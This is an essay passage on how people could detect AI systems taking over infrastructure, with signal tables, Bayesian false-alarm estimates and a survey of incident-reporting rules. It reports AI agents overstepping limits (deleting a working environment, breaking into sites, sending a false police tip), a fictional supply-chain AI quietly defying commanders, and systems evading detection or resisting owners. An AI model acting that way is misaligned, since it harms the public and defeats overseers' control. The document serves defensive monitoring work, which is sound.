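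Electricity use and robot production are easy to follow in the news, but they are poor evidence because they rise under all four explanations. Ownership, service and agent behaviour are more useful, but most records of them are private.

Displacement is the hardest to tell apart from ordinary investment, because the two differ mainly in scale and in whether anyone can stop them. Displacement may not involve a hostile system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes many AI systems competing for resources so quickly that they exhaust an energy supply or the cash in a financial market before people can intervene. It recommends something like a circuit breaker for such accidents, and an escalating response to a system that deliberately undermines human control. Mistaking an accident for deliberate action, or the reverse, could therefore lead to the wrong response.

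To check whether an AI system has seized their infrastructure, owners can use the control they are supposed to have, for example by cancelling a large order or running a plant manually for a day. If the system resisted, that would be strong evidence of seizure. If it complied, that would be weaker evidence of safety, because it might accept a short interruption that didn't threaten its plans.

### Which signals would come first?

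An AI system without robots can acquire only what it can get through software, so the earliest signals would probably involve computing power and money. The table gives a likely order of stages, though some could overlap.

| Stage | What it might look like | Who would notice first | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and money | Jobs nobody ordered, unexplained cloud bills | AI developers, cloud providers, banks | Software faults, hackers |
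| Companies and utilities | Changes of ownership, AI systems with ever wider permissions | Boards, staff, company registries, grid operators | Mergers, cost-cutting |
| Robots and factories | Large orders for motors, chips and machine tools | Suppliers, customs officials | An automation boom |
| Mines, power plants and land | Permits, grid requests, cleared ground | Regulators, neighbours, satellite companies | A commodity boom |
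| Physical removal | Power cuts, missing equipment | Customers | Theft, planned replacement |

The incidents of 2026 belong to the first row. Signals at this stage come early but can be very small. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a highly active AI agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day for about $75. That is about $27,000 a year, which a large company might not notice on its cloud bill.

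Dismantling is at the other end of the table. A missing transformer is obvious, but a system that still depended on the grid would be unlikely to remove one. By the time it did so deliberately, it would probably have its own power supply and repair robots, and people would have lost most of their control over it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

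Dismantling by mistake could come much earlier. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the working software environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent controlling demolition machines could make a similar mistake with a building, and the damage would be much harder to repair.

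An AI system could begin seizing infrastructure years before dismantling it without anyone recognising the seizure, because each step may be an ordinary transaction. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution has deliberately put in charge of something. In their fictional example of the second kind, a defence ministry lets an AI system manage its supply chains. Over six months, the system reroutes supplies and makes purchases that depart from what commanders want, but each decision has a plausible justification. There is no break-in to investigate, and the ministry discovers the problem only when a front-line unit runs short of supplies in combat.

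From outside, hostile acquisition might show up as contracts going to fewer suppliers, budgets that no longer match the stated strategy, or repeated amendments that widen what the system may do. A new finance director might also cause all three. Bollinger and colleagues rate these records as easy to monitor but only moderately informative.

People inside the institution have better evidence, but they may stop looking at it. Bollinger and colleagues found that staff check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Suppose staff at a grid company used to overrule one in 20 of an AI system's decisions and now overrule one in 1,000. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The company could find out by adding a few deliberate errors to the decisions staff review and counting how many they catch.

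### How much is one alarm worth?

Even a good warning signal can produce mostly false alarms if hostile acquisition is rare. Nobody has measured the real rates, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose AI systems have secretly taken over 100 of 100,000 fast-growing companies. A signal that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 would flag 80 real cases and about 4,995 false ones. Only about 1.6% of the flagged companies would be real cases.

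The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if hostile ÷ chance if ordinary)

The odds before are 1 to 999. The ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so the signal raises the odds to 16 to 999.

A second signal that is equally accurate and independent of the first multiplies the odds by 16 again. Both signals would flag 64 of the 100 real cases and about 250 ordinary companies, so a company flagged by both would have about a 20% chance of being a real case. Independence means that an ordinary company with one false alarm is no more likely than other ordinary companies to have the second.

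A commodity boom can destroy that independence. Suppose one signal is unusually large purchases of scrap copper and the other is a rush to buy mining land. Suppose also that a copper boom is driving 4% of ordinary companies to expand, and that these companies each have a 90% chance of setting off each signal, compared with about 1.5% for other ordinary companies. Each signal still has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but the false alarms now often coincide. About 3,260 ordinary companies would set off both signals, instead of 250, and the probability that a company flagged by both is a real case would drop from 20% to 1.9%.

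| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Probability of hostile acquisition |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.1% |
| One signal checked, no alarm | 0.02% |
| One alarm | 1.6% |
| Two alarms, independent | 20% |
| Two alarms, when a boom can cause both | 1.9% |
| Two alarms, at a company the boom doesn't affect | 75% |

The last row shows why an analyst should compare a company with others in the same business. Only about 20 ordinary companies outside the booming businesses would set off both signals, so setting off both would be strong evidence of hostile acquisition there, but it would be no evidence in the booming businesses.

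It is therefore better to combine signals that have different innocent explanations. High copper prices can explain why a company buys a mine, but not why one of its AI agents used someone else's password. But the signals may still fail together, because a system that avoids setting off one may well avoid setting off another.

Repeated checks create further false alarms. If an ordinary company has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, independent of other months, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. At the same 5% rate, checking 500 ordinary sites once would raise about 25 false alarms.

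A 1.6% probability may justify a phone call or a request for records, but hardly the shutdown of a power station that serves a million people. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Could a capable system hide, or act too fast?

The 80% in the example assumes that the system does little to avoid detection, but a very capable system might do a lot. If it could reduce the chance of an alarm to 5%, the same as for an ordinary company, neither an alarm nor the lack of one would help tell the two apart. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that methods for detecting loss of control have already fallen behind what AI systems can do.

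The usual reply is that large projects are hard to hide because they need energy, freight and labour. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay about whether a company could secretly use AI to speed up its own AI research, lists similar reasons to doubt that it could. A large workforce might leak the secret, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the computers would use an enormous amount of power.

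Energy is the most dependable of these traces, because no technology removes the need for it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that economists already use energy data to check official economic figures. It also suggests tracking key computer components through customs records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes a Meta site in Ohio that is partly housed in weatherproof tents. Epoch AI studied the site using land-use maps and gas-turbine permits in addition to its usual images of cooling equipment, and estimates that it uses 691 megawatts.

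Anyone who needs a lot of metal will also find it hard to avoid freight. Suppose a hidden mining operation supplies 280,000 tonnes of copper a year, about 1% of world demand. If its concentrate is 25% copper, it has to move about 3,000 tonnes of concentrate a day, or 100 lorry loads of 30 tonnes each. Smelting the copper at the mine would reduce the traffic but require a smelter and more power on site.

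Labour is a weaker trace when robots build and run a project, because few people are there to talk to neighbours and journalists or report wrongdoing. *How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar point about small data centres, which employ fewer people. Traces from labour would therefore be most useful before robots could replace construction crews and engineers.

Records can show who owns computing hardware even where the buildings that house it are hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that records of each chip's successive owners, together with whistleblower programmes, could work even if someone spread a project over many small sites.

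*Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a possible agreement between the United States and China, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million missing, enough to run a very large number of AI agents. The estimate assumes that governments and chip companies share their customer records, which they don't do now.

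Fast growth is a separate difficulty because evidence arrives late. An industry that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during the D days the evidence takes to arrive. If customs figures are two months late, an industry that doubles once a year grows by only 12% before the figures appear, while one that doubles every 16 days, as in Binder's most speculative solar design, grows about 13-fold.

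The physical reply therefore holds for a system that has to build up from today's factories, since the first doubling of energy output would probably take years. It fails for Yudkowsky's week-long route to nanotechnology, where any warning would have to come from the AI system's own records.

### Who has to report what?

AI companies hold most of those records. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed.

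Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses and calls for companies to keep logs that are hard to alter and to investigate the underlying cause. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it, which gives companies a reason to write less.

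After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website, the White House's AI task force said companies must disclose such incidents. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define a reportable incident in much the same narrow way, and no known breakout has clearly met that definition.

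The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Dismantling a substation would clearly qualify, but seizing one in working order might not, because the power would stay on. The European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. A lawful purchase by a company whose AI system makes all the decisions would probably fall outside all of these definitions, including the American agencies' definition of a control incident, if the owners had told the system to expand.

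Reports can also arrive late. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics site, and then sent the message to a general public inbox. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, the company didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before the company knew about the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would hardly have shortened it.

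*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method from intelligence agencies to recognise danger before a serious incident, using seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, many incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it began in a test but reached another company's real systems.

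One of the seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give restricted software, higher permissions, human helpers and data as examples, all of which belong to the early stages. None involves metal, land or electricity.

The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for incidents in conversations that users post online. Bollinger and colleagues report that the observatory found 698 credible cases of scheming or related behaviour in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 in July alone, almost double June's total. Some of the increase may come from wider use of agents and more people posting about them, which is the commodity-boom problem again. A count per million hours of agent use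 would be more informative, but only AI companies could supply it.

The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies, including financially. They think cloud companies are the best place to look for an escaped agent, because most advanced AI reasoning passes through a few of them. A regulator with access to the companies' data could often see an agent's unexpected connections to other systems, which outsiders rarely can.

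That would not cover models that people run on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that includes these models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

Utilities have different evidence, such as meter readings, grid requests and signs of intrusion. A pending US rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but important details were still unsettled in September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). An AI company that finds an agent with unexplained passwords and a utility that finds an unknown user in its control software could be looking at the same event, but somebody would have to compare their reports to notice.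 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and assigning responsibilities among the work still to do.
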